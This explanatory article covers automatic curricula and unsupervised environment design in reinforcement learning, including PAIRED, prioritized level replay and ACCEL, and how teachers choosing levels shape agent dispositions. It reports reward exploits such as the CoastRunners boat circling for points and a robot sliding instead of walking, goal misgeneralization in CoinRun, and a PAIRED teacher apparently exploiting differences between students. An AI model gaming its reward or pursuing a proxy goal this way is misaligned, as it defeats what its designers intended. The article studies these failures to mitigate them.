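# Automatic curricula and unsupervised environment design as selectors of agent dispositions

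## Levels, teachers and behavioural dispositions

An automatic curriculum is a procedure that chooses an artificial agent's training tasks while the agent is learning, usually according to how well it is doing. Much of the work on automatic curricula is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Researchers developed them mainly to make agents more capable. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) argued that developers can rarely list by hand every situation an agent should train on, and proposed automating the job. But a curriculum also affects how an agent tends to use its abilities, because it determines which behaviours get the chance to earn reward.

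A reinforcement-learning agent takes a series of actions in an environment, commonly a simulated one. Its *policy* gives the probability of each available action in each situation. After every action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and the *return* is the total reward over one episode, a single run from start to finish. Designers usually discount the return, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The simplest training method described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) is REINFORCE. The agent plays episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm then makes each action it took more probable, in proportion to the return that followed. Later methods first subtract an estimate of the return the agent usually gets from that situation, so that actions gain probability only when they turn out better than usual. Both approaches strengthen whatever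 behaviour earned return in the episodes the agent played.

Many environments leave some features unspecified, such as the positions of the walls and goal in a maze. Dennis and colleagues call these features free parameters, and a *level* is one complete setting of them, such as a maze with its walls and goal in particular positions. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes training with a curriculum as a repeated cycle in which a *teacher* picks a task, a *student* (the agent in training) attempts it, and the learning algorithm updates the student's policy. The teacher is a program, often just a scoring formula. Dennis and colleagues gave the name *unsupervised environment design*, or UED, to automatically choosing free parameters so that the levels adapt to the student.

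The teacher's influence on behaviour follows from what training maximises. Write Λ(θ) for the share of training that goes to level θ, and V(π; θ) for the return that policy π can expect there. The expected return over the whole of training, in the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, is then

V(π; Λ) = Σ Λ(θ) · V(π; θ),

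which is an average over levels, weighted by how often the student plays each one. A level with zero weight drops out of the sum. If two policies act alike on every level the student plays and differently on all the others, they score the same, and the reward gives no direct reason to end up with one and not the other.

Very small weights have nearly the same effect. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a bad habit does harm on one level in a thousand. Getting rid of the habit then raises the average return by at most 0.001, and training can easily stop before achieving so small a gain. If the teacher raises the share of those levels to one half, the same habit can lower the average return by up to 0.5, even though the reward function is the same. An adaptive teacher also changes the weights as the student changes, so the student's current behaviour affects what it trains on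 next.

Training still shapes how the agent behaves on levels it never played, because one neural network usually controls it on all levels, and what the network learns on some carries over to the rest. How it carries over depends partly on which solutions are easiest for the network and algorithm to learn, and partly on chance.

A *disposition* is a stable tendency in an agent's behaviour across levels, such as pursuing a particular goal, hedging, or exploiting faults in the reward. The word implies nothing about inner experience. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) also defines goals by behaviour. Under its definition, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view that behaviour as performing the task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or wants to reach it. Several goals may fit the same behaviour.

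One experiment by Shah and colleagues isolates the effect of training situations on a disposition. In a small grid world, all agents had the same reward function, gaining a point for each apple they collected and losing a point for each collision with a monster. They could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. When tested on episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

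### Four rules for choosing levels

The simplest teacher ignores the student. *Domain randomization* draws levels from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one, however the student is doing. A worst-case teacher instead picks the level on which the student's return is lowest. A regret teacher picks the level on which the student falls furthest short of what is possible there. *Regret* is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the student gets:

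regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

The remaining rule applies where each attempt either succeeds or fails. If p is the student's success rate on a level, the *learnability* of the level is p(1−p), which is highest when the student succeeds half the time. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a teacher that trains the student on the levels with the highest learnability, mixed with random ones. The score comes from Tzannetos and colleagues, who give its general form as p(p*−p), where p* is the best success rate any policy can reach.

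Four levels are enough to distinguish these rules. In this example, the student receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so its expected return on a level is its success rate.

| Level | Best possible success rate | Student's success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nearly mastered | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| B: sometimes solved | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
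| C: impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: solvable, never solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Uniform domain randomization gives each level a quarter of the training, including the impossible C and the nearly mastered A. The worst-case rule scores C and D equally, since the student gets no return on either. This is a serious defect in practice, because a teacher rewarded for the student's low return can always produce it by building an unsolvable level. Dennis and colleagues show mazes like this, with goals the student cannot reach. The regret rule selects D, since C scores zero when even the best possible policy fails there, and the learnability rule selects B.

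Whether D or B is the better choice depends on how much the student can learn from D. As long as the student never succeeds on D, every episode there returns zero and the basic REINFORCE update changes nothing. Choosing levels by regret therefore finds the largest shortfall, but practice may not reduce it. Learnability is closer to an estimate of how much practice will help. Tzannetos and colleagues analysed a very simple learner that takes one of two actions in a single step and learns by REINFORCE. They showed that its expected progress from practising a task is 2ηp(1−p/p*), where η is the learning rate. This is zero both for a task the student never solves and for one it has mastered. Rutherford and colleagues explain p(1−p) more intuitively, as the chance of a successful episode to learn from, p, multiplied by the room left for improvement, 1−p. It is also the variance of a success-or-failure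 outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the student is.

On the solvable levels in the table, learnability is regret multiplied by p, so the two scores differ most where the student nearly always fails. If a bad habit makes the student fail a level every time, that level has maximum regret and zero learnability. A strict learnability teacher will not select the level until the student sometimes solves it, either by accident or through what it learns elsewhere. A regret teacher will keep selecting it, but training pushes against the habit only once the student's exploration produces a success. Regret is also hard to compute because it depends on the best achievable return, which is unknown in all but the simplest tasks, so working methods rely on estimates. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, gets its estimate from a second agent.

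Except for learnability, these rules come from much older ones for decisions under ignorance, where the result of a choice depends on the state of the world and the chooser has no probabilities for the possible states. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all the states as equally likely, as uniform domain randomization does with levels. Abraham Wald's maximin rule takes the option with the best worst outcome, and Leonard Savage's *minimax regret* rule takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such criteria axiomatically, and Dennis and colleagues used Milnor's terms when they matched each criterion to a kind of teacher. Jiang illustrates the setting with an ice-cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. In cold, warm and hot weather respectively, a small order earns $250, $200 and $150, a medium order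 $200, $500 and $500, and a large order $100, $300 and $750. Laplace's and Wald's rules both select the medium order, which has the highest average ($400) and the best worst case ($200). Savage's rule selects the large order, whose greatest regret is $200, compared with $250 for the medium one. Learnability comes from educational psychology, where the "zone of proximal development" refers to tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the learner.

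Savage's rule ranks policies, but a teacher has to choose levels. A game connects the two, in which the teacher tries to maximise the student's regret and the student tries to minimise it. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the student follows a minimax regret policy. Dennis and colleagues proved that such a policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, under two conditions. Some single policy must succeed on all of those levels, and outcomes must divide into successes and failures, with a gap between the two groups that is wider than the spread within either. Maximin offers no such guarantee. If one policy earns 0 on both of two levels and another earns 100 on one and −1 on the other, maximin prefers the first.

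The guarantee covers only the levels in the game, and only if training reaches the equilibrium. The blog post *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* counters any broader reading with the example of a student that recognises each training level and follows a separate memorised route through it. This student has zero regret on every training level and so satisfies the minimax regret rule, but it may still fail on a new level. Low regret on a small set of levels is therefore compatible with quite different dispositions.

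### Proxy goals and exploits

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In most of the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" requires the same moves as "go to the cheese". Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*, meaning one that leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal on most training levels but not on others. A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a *distinguishing level*, because a mouse that heads for the corner there loses return under the intended goal. On a level that does not distinguish the goals, any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on that level never penalises pursuing the proxy.

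*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent that looked correct in training competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The agent could still play the level but pursued the wrong goal, which distinguishes this from a failure of ability, such as getting stuck. Both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the behaviour, though additional experiments favoured "move right". Consistent with the weighted average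 above, placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout. An *exploit*, by contrast, is behaviour that earns high coded reward through a fault in the reward, in the simulator or in the program that checks the agent's answers. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it circled indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players. Agents can also exploit faults in a simulator. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes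 a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Regret-based teachers can help correct proxy goals, but they can also encourage exploits. If the mouse always heads for the corner, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so a regret teacher will choose those mazes, and the reward in them favours the cheese. In the boat race, a student that races as people do might score 100 when circling the lagoon would score 120. Its regret under the coded reward would then be at least 20, even though it is doing what the designers wanted, and a teacher choosing among many courses would tend to favour those with a lagoon. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on the distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in just such rare cases. Whether these curricula make agents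 robust or concentrate training on the levels where an exploit scores highest therefore depends heavily on how good the reward is in the unusual levels that the teacher selects.

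## How PAIRED builds levels that separate two agents

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates regret by comparing two agents. The *protagonist* is the student that PAIRED aims to train. The *antagonist* has the same design and learns on the same levels. The teacher earns reward for building levels where the antagonist does better than the protagonist.

### One round of training

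In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, the teacher is itself a neural network that learns by reinforcement. Each round starts from an empty grid with 169 free cells. The teacher places the agent's starting position, then the goal, and then up to 50 blocks of wall, one at a time. Its input includes the map so far and a random vector, which allows it to build a different maze each round. Both students then play several episodes in the finished maze, each observing only a small area around itself. From their returns the algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret:

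regret ≈ antagonist's best return − protagonist's mean return.

The teacher and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three networks then update, and the next round begins.

Neither student can change the other's return, so the protagonist can narrow the gap only by raising its own return, and the antagonist can widen it only in the same way. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes both students as maximising ordinary return, and only the teacher as maximising the gap. The teacher influences the protagonist's behaviour only through the levels it builds, where the protagonist gains most from learning to do what the antagonist can do and it cannot.

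The teacher gets no reward for an impossible level, such as a maze whose goal is walled off, because both students score zero. It also gets no reward for a maze that both students solve equally fast. The teacher is rewarded when the antagonist reaches the goal and the protagonist does not, and in that case the antagonist's success proves that the maze can be solved.

Among mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails, a bonus for speed gives the teacher the most reward for the easiest one. In the mazes of Jiang and colleagues, an agent that reaches the goal after T steps receives 1 − T/250, and one that fails receives nothing. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 25 steps and the other in 200. The gap between their rewards is 0.9 in the first maze and 0.2 in the second, so the teacher gets more reward for building the first. Once the protagonist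 learns to solve that maze as quickly as the antagonist, the gap disappears and the teacher has to find a harder one. Dennis and colleagues argue that this produces a curriculum of gradually increasing difficulty without anyone having to define difficulty.

The team compared the antagonist's best episode with the protagonist's average because this made the estimate less noisy. It also affects which levels pay. Suppose that success is worth 1, that both students succeed with the same probability p, and that each plays two episodes. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so the expected gap is

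1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p).

This is the learnability score, and it is positive even though the two students are equally good. With more episodes, the expected gap approaches 1 − p, which is the protagonist's true regret if the level is solvable. A teacher trained on this estimate will therefore also build levels that two equally good students solve only some of the time.

### What the theorems guarantee

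Dennis and colleagues' first theorem shows that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level, under two assumptions. Some single policy must succeed on all of those levels, and the gap between the lowest payoff for success and the highest payoff for failure must be wider than the range of payoffs within either group. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level then has regret smaller than this gap on every level. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap there, so minimax regret cannot select it.

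The speed bonus steers the teacher towards easy levels, but a large bonus violates these conditions and can favour speed over reliability. Under the reward 1 − T/250, successful returns range from almost 0 to almost 1 while failure earns 0, so two successes can differ by much more than the worst success differs from a failure. An agent that searches every maze thoroughly and reaches the goal on step 240 earns 0.04, and its regret is nearly as large as if it had failed. The theorem then no longer rules out a policy that is quick in most mazes and fails in some solvable ones. It would apply again if the bonus made up less than half of the largest possible reward.

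The second theorem connects the rule to PAIRED's three-player game. Suppose the protagonist, antagonist and teacher are at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose also the teacher and antagonist are *jointly* giving their best response to the protagonist, meaning they could not widen the gap even by changing the level and the antagonist's policy together. Then the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy.

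The proof merges the teacher and the antagonist into one player, who chooses both a level and a policy for playing it. This player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the two are playing a zero-sum game. The joint condition means that the merged player is playing a best response to the protagonist. The protagonist is also playing a best response, so the two are at an equilibrium of this game. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimises its worst-case loss. That loss is regret, so the protagonist minimises its maximum regret.

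The joint condition is hard to meet. Imagine a maze game in which some doors need a key and neither student has learned to use keys. The teacher gains nothing by starting to build locked mazes, because the antagonist fails in them too. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to use keys, because no maze requires one. The teacher and antagonist would gain only by changing together, so this can be an equilibrium even though the protagonist still has high regret on every locked maze.

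Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that at equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the antagonist cannot outperform it at equilibrium, and if the antagonist did better on some other level, the teacher would switch to that level. The strength of this guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is.

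### Tests in mazes and on a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents in human-designed mazes that the agents had not seen in training. The hardest were Labyrinth, a long spiral, and Maze, which has many dead ends. Each method produced five agents from different random seeds, and each agent made ten attempts at each maze. PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40% of attempts at Labyrinth and 18% at Maze. Agents from worst-case training succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those from domain randomization never solved Labyrinth. During training under PAIRED, the shortest route to the goal kept getting longer, and the protagonists learned to solve the longer mazes. The other two methods showed no such progress.

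In the original comparison, however, PAIRED could place more blocks than randomization, which Jiang and colleagues, a team that included Dennis, later reported was limited to 25. When they allowed both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than randomization. When they gave both 25 blocks and trained for 250 million steps, compared with 3 billion in the original PAIRED results, PAIRED's average return over eight test mazes was 0.2, against 0.4 for randomization. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also found the two methods very similar in standard mazes. Some of PAIRED's original advantage may therefore have come from the extra walls rather than from how it placed them.

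The other experiment used a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. A level was a sequence of extra torques, or turning forces, on the robot's joints. After 100 iterations of preliminary training, Dennis and colleagues gradually raised the limit on these torques over 300 iterations, from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. At full strength, the worst-case teacher made the task impossible, and the student's reward fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's teacher gained no reward from disabling both students, and the task remained feasible. When the researchers then changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, PAIRED's agents performed better than those from worst-case training. This is good evidence that regret works better than the worst-case rule, but the experiment did not include domain randomization.

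### When the gap stops measuring a weakness

The antagonist is only a substitute for the best possible policy, and it may be a poor one. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if training does not converge, PAIRED only pushes the protagonist to match the antagonist. If the antagonist stops improving, the curriculum can stall too.

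*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* gives a real example, using mazes in which agents may need a key to reach the goal. Both of PAIRED's students train on the same levels, so an obstacle that is new to one is usually new to the other. The teacher is therefore unlikely to build mazes that require the key, and PAIRED's agents did extremely poorly in test mazes that required it. Both students could have had a strong habit of ignoring keys, and the teacher would have received no reward for exposing it.

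A second problem is that the antagonist can be ahead for reasons that have little to do with useful skill. Jiang and colleagues applied PAIRED to a car-racing game, where the teacher draws a closed track by choosing up to 12 control points for a curve. They found that PAIRED "overexploits" the differences between the students, building simple tracks that happen to favour the antagonist. The tracks became less complex as training went on, and in the end the protagonist could not drive even the game's original, easier tracks. On copies of 20 Formula One circuits, its average return was 19, compared with 341 for an agent trained by randomization.

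*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined how this happens. Early in training, the teacher found tracks on which the protagonist did badly. The protagonist never recovered, and its return stayed below the antagonist's throughout. After 5 million steps it still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. Because the teacher's reward depends only on the size of the gap between the students' returns, the teacher can keep earning reward from the same kind of level for as long as the gap lasts.

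A teacher can widen the gap even more easily if it can treat the two students differently. In the hopper experiment, both received the same torques, which the teacher chose without observing the robot. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes another robotics trial by the PAIRED team, in which the teacher could change a joint's resistance during an episode. Training did not work. The teacher seemed to distinguish the students, applying much stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully established how. The students may have begun to visit different states, so that the robot's current state revealed which of them was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that identified it. The definition of regret requires comparing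 two agents on the same level, and the gap in this trial no longer did that.

### Repairs to the teacher and the antagonist

Jiang and colleagues proposed REPAIRED, which adds a level buffer for each student. Each buffer holds the earlier levels with the highest estimated regret for that student. When the teacher builds a new level, both students play it so that the algorithm can score it, but they learn only when replaying levels from their buffers. If the teacher drifts towards simple tracks, the students can still practise on harder ones from earlier in training. The minimax regret guarantee still holds at equilibrium because the teacher and the buffers both favour high regret.

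The change raised PAIRED's average return from 19 to 293 on the Formula One circuits and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the 25-block mazes. The modified PAIRED still only matched randomization in the mazes and did worse than randomization in racing. Robust level replay, which selects among random levels and has no learned teacher, scored 534 in racing and 0.6 in the mazes.

Gur and colleagues instead changed how the teacher earns its reward. They were training agents to fill in web forms, and their teacher assembled websites from elements such as text boxes and menus. They identified a case in which maximising regret produces no curriculum. Suppose every level is solvable and the reward depends only on success, with no bonus for speed. The best possible return is then the same on every level, so the teacher maximises true regret by making the learner as likely as possible to fail. It can do this by adding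 steps, since the chance of completing a sequence by random exploration falls exponentially with its length. PAIRED's estimate of regret has the opposite problem. When both students fail, the gap between their returns is zero, so the teacher gets no signal to build something easier.

Their method, CoDE, has two parts. The first replaces the fixed antagonist with a group of learners and measures the best learner's average return minus the average of the whole group. Whichever agent happens to be ahead on a level sets the standard there. The second part is a reward for difficulty,

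(1[R > β] − 1[R < δ]) · N / N_max,

where R is the best learner's return, N is the number of elements in the level and N_max is the maximum allowed. Each bracketed condition counts as 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise. The teacher thus earns more for larger levels when the best learner scores above β, and loses more for them when it scores below δ. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) had already used a similar budget, which encouraged the teacher to build less while the agents were failing.

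CoDE's agents succeeded 92% to 98% of the time on five kinds of unseen website, compared with 6% to 20% for PAIRED's. In mazes made up of several subtasks, such as fetching a key and opening a door, CoDE's agents succeeded 45% of the time and PAIRED's 16%. Gur and colleagues used only two learners in the comparison with PAIRED, so the improvement did not come from having more learners. Much of it came from the difficulty reward, so the curriculum depended heavily on a designer's judgement that more elements make a task harder. Gur and colleagues acknowledge that this will not always be true. CoDE has no fixed antagonist, so it also lacks the partnership that the second theorem assumes.

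Mediratta and colleagues kept PAIRED's basic design but changed the training in two ways. They added a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how varied a network's choices are. Without it, the teacher often settled early on a narrow range of levels. They also added behavioural cloning, which trains one student to imitate the other's actions. The protagonist can then learn from the antagonist how to solve a level that it might never solve by exploring on its own.

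In 25-block mazes, PAIRED solved 24% of test attempts. Cloning the antagonist lowered this to 18%, while the entropy bonus raised it to 45%. Using both raised it to 59%, close to the 64% of robust level replay. In car racing, the best version combined the entropy bonus with students that imitated each other, and it clearly outperformed robust level replay on the Formula One circuits. A learned teacher can therefore compete with selection from random levels, but the best combination differed between the two games.

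Cloning can also change the protagonist's dispositions by passing on the antagonist's habits, including any that happened to be harmless on the training levels. With PAIRED's ordinary reward alone, the protagonist can match the antagonist's score by different means. Mediratta and colleagues found that, in environments where the protagonist was not falling behind, cloning could make it less robust in unfamiliar situations.

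Some recent methods don't use an antagonist. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) introduces SHED, which rewards the teacher for the student's measured progress. SHED tests the student on 10 to 15 fixed levels before and after each training level. The teacher's reward is the total improvement, minus a penalty when the improvement is uneven. A level that produces a large gap but doesn't improve the student, like the simple racing tracks, would earn the teacher no reward. With only 50 training levels per student, SHED did better than PAIRED and the other methods tested in a lunar-landing game, a two-legged walking task and mazes. PAIRED's results varied widely between random seeds. However, SHED's teacher first needed practice on about 2,500 levels with a succession of students, and it gets no reward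 for correcting a habit that does no harm on the few test levels.

*SPADE* (2026), a method for training language models, also uses a performance gap but compares the agent with itself. The teacher writes a task and a hint of a few sentences, and earns a high reward when the agent succeeds with the hint and fails without it. Under idealised assumptions, the agent performs optimally without hints on every valid task at every equilibrium in which the players do not randomise. A hint could in principle overcome the problem with keys, because it can tell the agent about something that neither of PAIRED's students would have discovered. But the teacher can earn reward only for weaknesses that a hint can fix.

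## How prioritized level replay and ACCEL keep and edit levels

PAIRED's teacher has to learn how to build useful levels, and many of its failures come from that learning. *Prioritized level replay* has no learned teacher. It generates levels at random, scores them with a formula, and uses the scores to choose which ones to keep in a buffer for the student to replay. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) also makes small random changes to levels from the buffer. In both methods, the student gets much of its practice on levels from the buffer, so its habits depend on the scoring formula and on which levels the generator or editor can produce.

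### Replaying levels with large prediction errors

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021) designed prioritized level replay for environments that can generate a level from a number and reproduce it later. At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses at random between a new level and one the student has already played. After the student plays the level and learns from it, the algorithm scores the level based on that episode and records when it was played. If the supply of levels is unlimited, the buffer of stored levels has a fixed size. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest chance of replay, but only if the new one scores higher.

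The score comes from errors in the student's own predictions. Alongside its policy, the student learns a *value function*, V(s), which predicts the discounted return from situation s onwards. The prediction error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The error is positive when the step turns out better than predicted. To judge the rest of the episode, the algorithm adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

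Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights shrink. The level's score is the average size of Aₜ over the T steps of the episode, ignoring its sign:

score = (1/T) Σ |Aₜ|.

The errors become small if the student always fails a level, because the value function learns to predict failure, and also once the student has mastered a level. They stay large on levels the student solves only some of the time. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the student correctly predicts its own success rate, p. A success then produces an error of 1 − p and a failure an error of −p, so the average size is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). In this simple case, the score is twice the learnability.

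When the algorithm replays a level, it picks level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · hᵢ^(1/β) / Σⱼ hⱼ^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ).

The first term depends on the scores, where hᵢ is 1 divided by the level's rank and the highest score has rank 1. A smaller β concentrates replay on the top ranks. The second term depends on *staleness*, the time since the student last played the level, where c is the number of episodes so far and Cᵢ is the episode in which the student last played level i. Staleness matters because an old score describes an earlier version of the student, which may since have learned the level or forgotten it. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two terms. In a comparison of settings, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel found gains only when the formula used both.

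The formula can concentrate practice on very few levels. In Jiang and colleagues' later maze experiments, β and ρ were both 0.3 and the buffer held 4,000 levels. With those values, the top-ranked level receives about 87% of the score-based probability, the second 9% and the third 2%. Even with the staleness term included, the top level has a 61% chance of being replayed next. Its rank can change as soon as the student plays it again, so the curriculum can move quickly from one weakness to another. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this sampling scheme for its buffer.

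The first large test of prioritized level replay used Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 100 unseen ones. On average, replay raised the test return to 128% of what uniform sampling achieved. The previous leading method, which alters the images the agent sees, reached 130%, and the two together reached 176%, the best result on the benchmark in 2021. The gains from replay alone varied by game. The return rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but stayed at 5.5 in Maze.

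Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel sorted the levels in two sets of grid-world puzzles by difficulty, for instance by the number of rooms, but withheld this information from the algorithm. Replay still moved towards harder levels as training went on. In the harder set, replay took about 4,000 updates to find a useful curriculum. After that, an agent with only 6,000 training levels outperformed one that sampled uniformly from roughly 4 billion.

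### Scoring new levels without training on them

The original score measures unpredictability rather than regret. Suppose a level gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, whatever the student does. The best prediction is 0.5, so the error is always 0.5 and the score stays high, although no policy could do better and the regret is zero. A student that reliably gets a mediocre return produces small errors, so it gets little practice on that level even though it could do better. Jiang and colleagues warned that the score may help to train the value function quickly but can bias long-term training towards high-variance policies, whose returns vary widely.

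They therefore replaced it with estimates of regret, and also changed which episodes train the student. In *robust* prioritized level replay, as in REPAIRED, the student learns only from replayed levels, and its episodes on new random levels are used only to score those levels.

The reason comes from a game with two teachers. One chooses levels that maximise regret, and the other chooses at random. Let p now stand for the share of training on the first teacher's levels, and let B⁺ and B⁻ be upper and lower limits on the return that any policy can get on any level. Jiang and colleagues proved that, at a Nash equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is within

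2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of training uses random levels, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. At p = 0.95 the bound is 0.1. When the student trains only on the regret teacher's levels, p is 1 and the bound is zero.

Their proof includes an example of how random levels can do harm. With convenient numbers, it has two special levels, X and Y, many ordinary levels and four possible policies:

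| Policy | Return on X | Return on Y | Return on each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| X specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X compromise | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Y compromise | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A student that picks one of the specialists at random has an expected regret of 0.5 on both X and Y, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. Now suppose half of training is split equally between X and Y, and the other half is on random levels, nearly all of them ordinary. Each specialist averages about 0.25, while each compromise averages 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30, so the student learns the compromises. If it alternates between them, its expected return on X is 0.3 and its regret there is 0.7. Without the random levels, the specialists average 0.5 and the compromises 0.3, so training favours the specialists again.

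Training on less data can therefore bring the student closer to minimax regret, because updates from random levels reinforce whatever works on common levels. But the specialists in the example get no reward on the ordinary levels.

In the experiments, half of all episodes were replays, so robust replay made half as many updates as the original from the same amount of play. It still did better, averaging 534 on the Formula One circuits and 0.6 in the 25-block mazes, against 408 and 0.5 for the original. In the mazes, it reached 0.7 when it trained for long enough to match the original's number of updates. Both versions used the same regret estimate within each game, so the improvement came from not training on the new levels. The theorem may not fully explain the improvement, since it applies only at equilibrium.

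### Two estimates of regret

Robust replay usually relies on one of two estimates. *Positive value loss* resembles the original score but counts only the steps from which the episode went better than predicted:

positive value loss = (1/T) Σ max(Aₜ, 0).

*MaxMC*, short for maximum Monte Carlo, compares the student's predictions with the highest return it has ever achieved on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − V(sₜ)).

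In effect, the student's best past attempt replaces PAIRED's antagonist. In the car-racing game, which gives rewards throughout each episode, Jiang and colleagues defined MaxMC more simply as R_max minus the value predicted at the start.

In a maze with the speed bonus described earlier, 1 − T/250, and a best route of 25 steps, a student that has failed every time has an R_max of 0. If its value function predicts 0.02 throughout the episode, MaxMC is 0 − 0.02 = −0.02, although the true regret is about 0.9. If the student then happens to reach the goal in 50 steps, R_max rises to 0.8, and MaxMC jumps to 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78 before the predictions change. The algorithm now treats the level as one of the most valuable instead of almost worthless, even though the student's policy has hardly changed.

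The two estimates diverge if the student fails its next ten attempts. MaxMC stays near 0.78 because R_max never falls. Positive value loss is high after the lucky episode but drops to zero after the next failure, because the return is lower than predicted. MaxMC therefore keeps sending the student back to levels where a rare behaviour once earned a high return, whether that behaviour was a skill or an exploit. The MaxMC score falls only as the predicted return approaches R_max.

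Neither estimate can show that a better policy exists if the student has never found it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* adds that students tend to do worse than predicted on hard levels, a shortfall that positive value loss ignores.

### ACCEL's cycle of replay and editing

Robust replay can find a good level and use it many times, but it cannot build on it. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, proposed ACCEL to do this. The buffer starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms. The algorithm then repeats the following cycle:

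1. It picks a level from the buffer by score and staleness, and the student trains on it.
2. It copies the level and makes a few random edits, such as adding or removing walls.
3. The student plays the edited copy without learning from it.
4. The algorithm estimates regret on both levels, normally by positive value loss, and keeps the copy if its score is high enough for the buffer.

In a minority of rounds, the algorithm instead takes a new level from the generator and scores it the same way. Edited levels affect the student's policy only if the algorithm later replays them, so ACCEL keeps robust replay's guarantee at equilibrium.

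The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If moving one wall changes the student's regret only slightly, a high-regret maze will have many high-regret neighbours. Some edits will make a maze impossible or trivial, and its score should then keep it out of the buffer.

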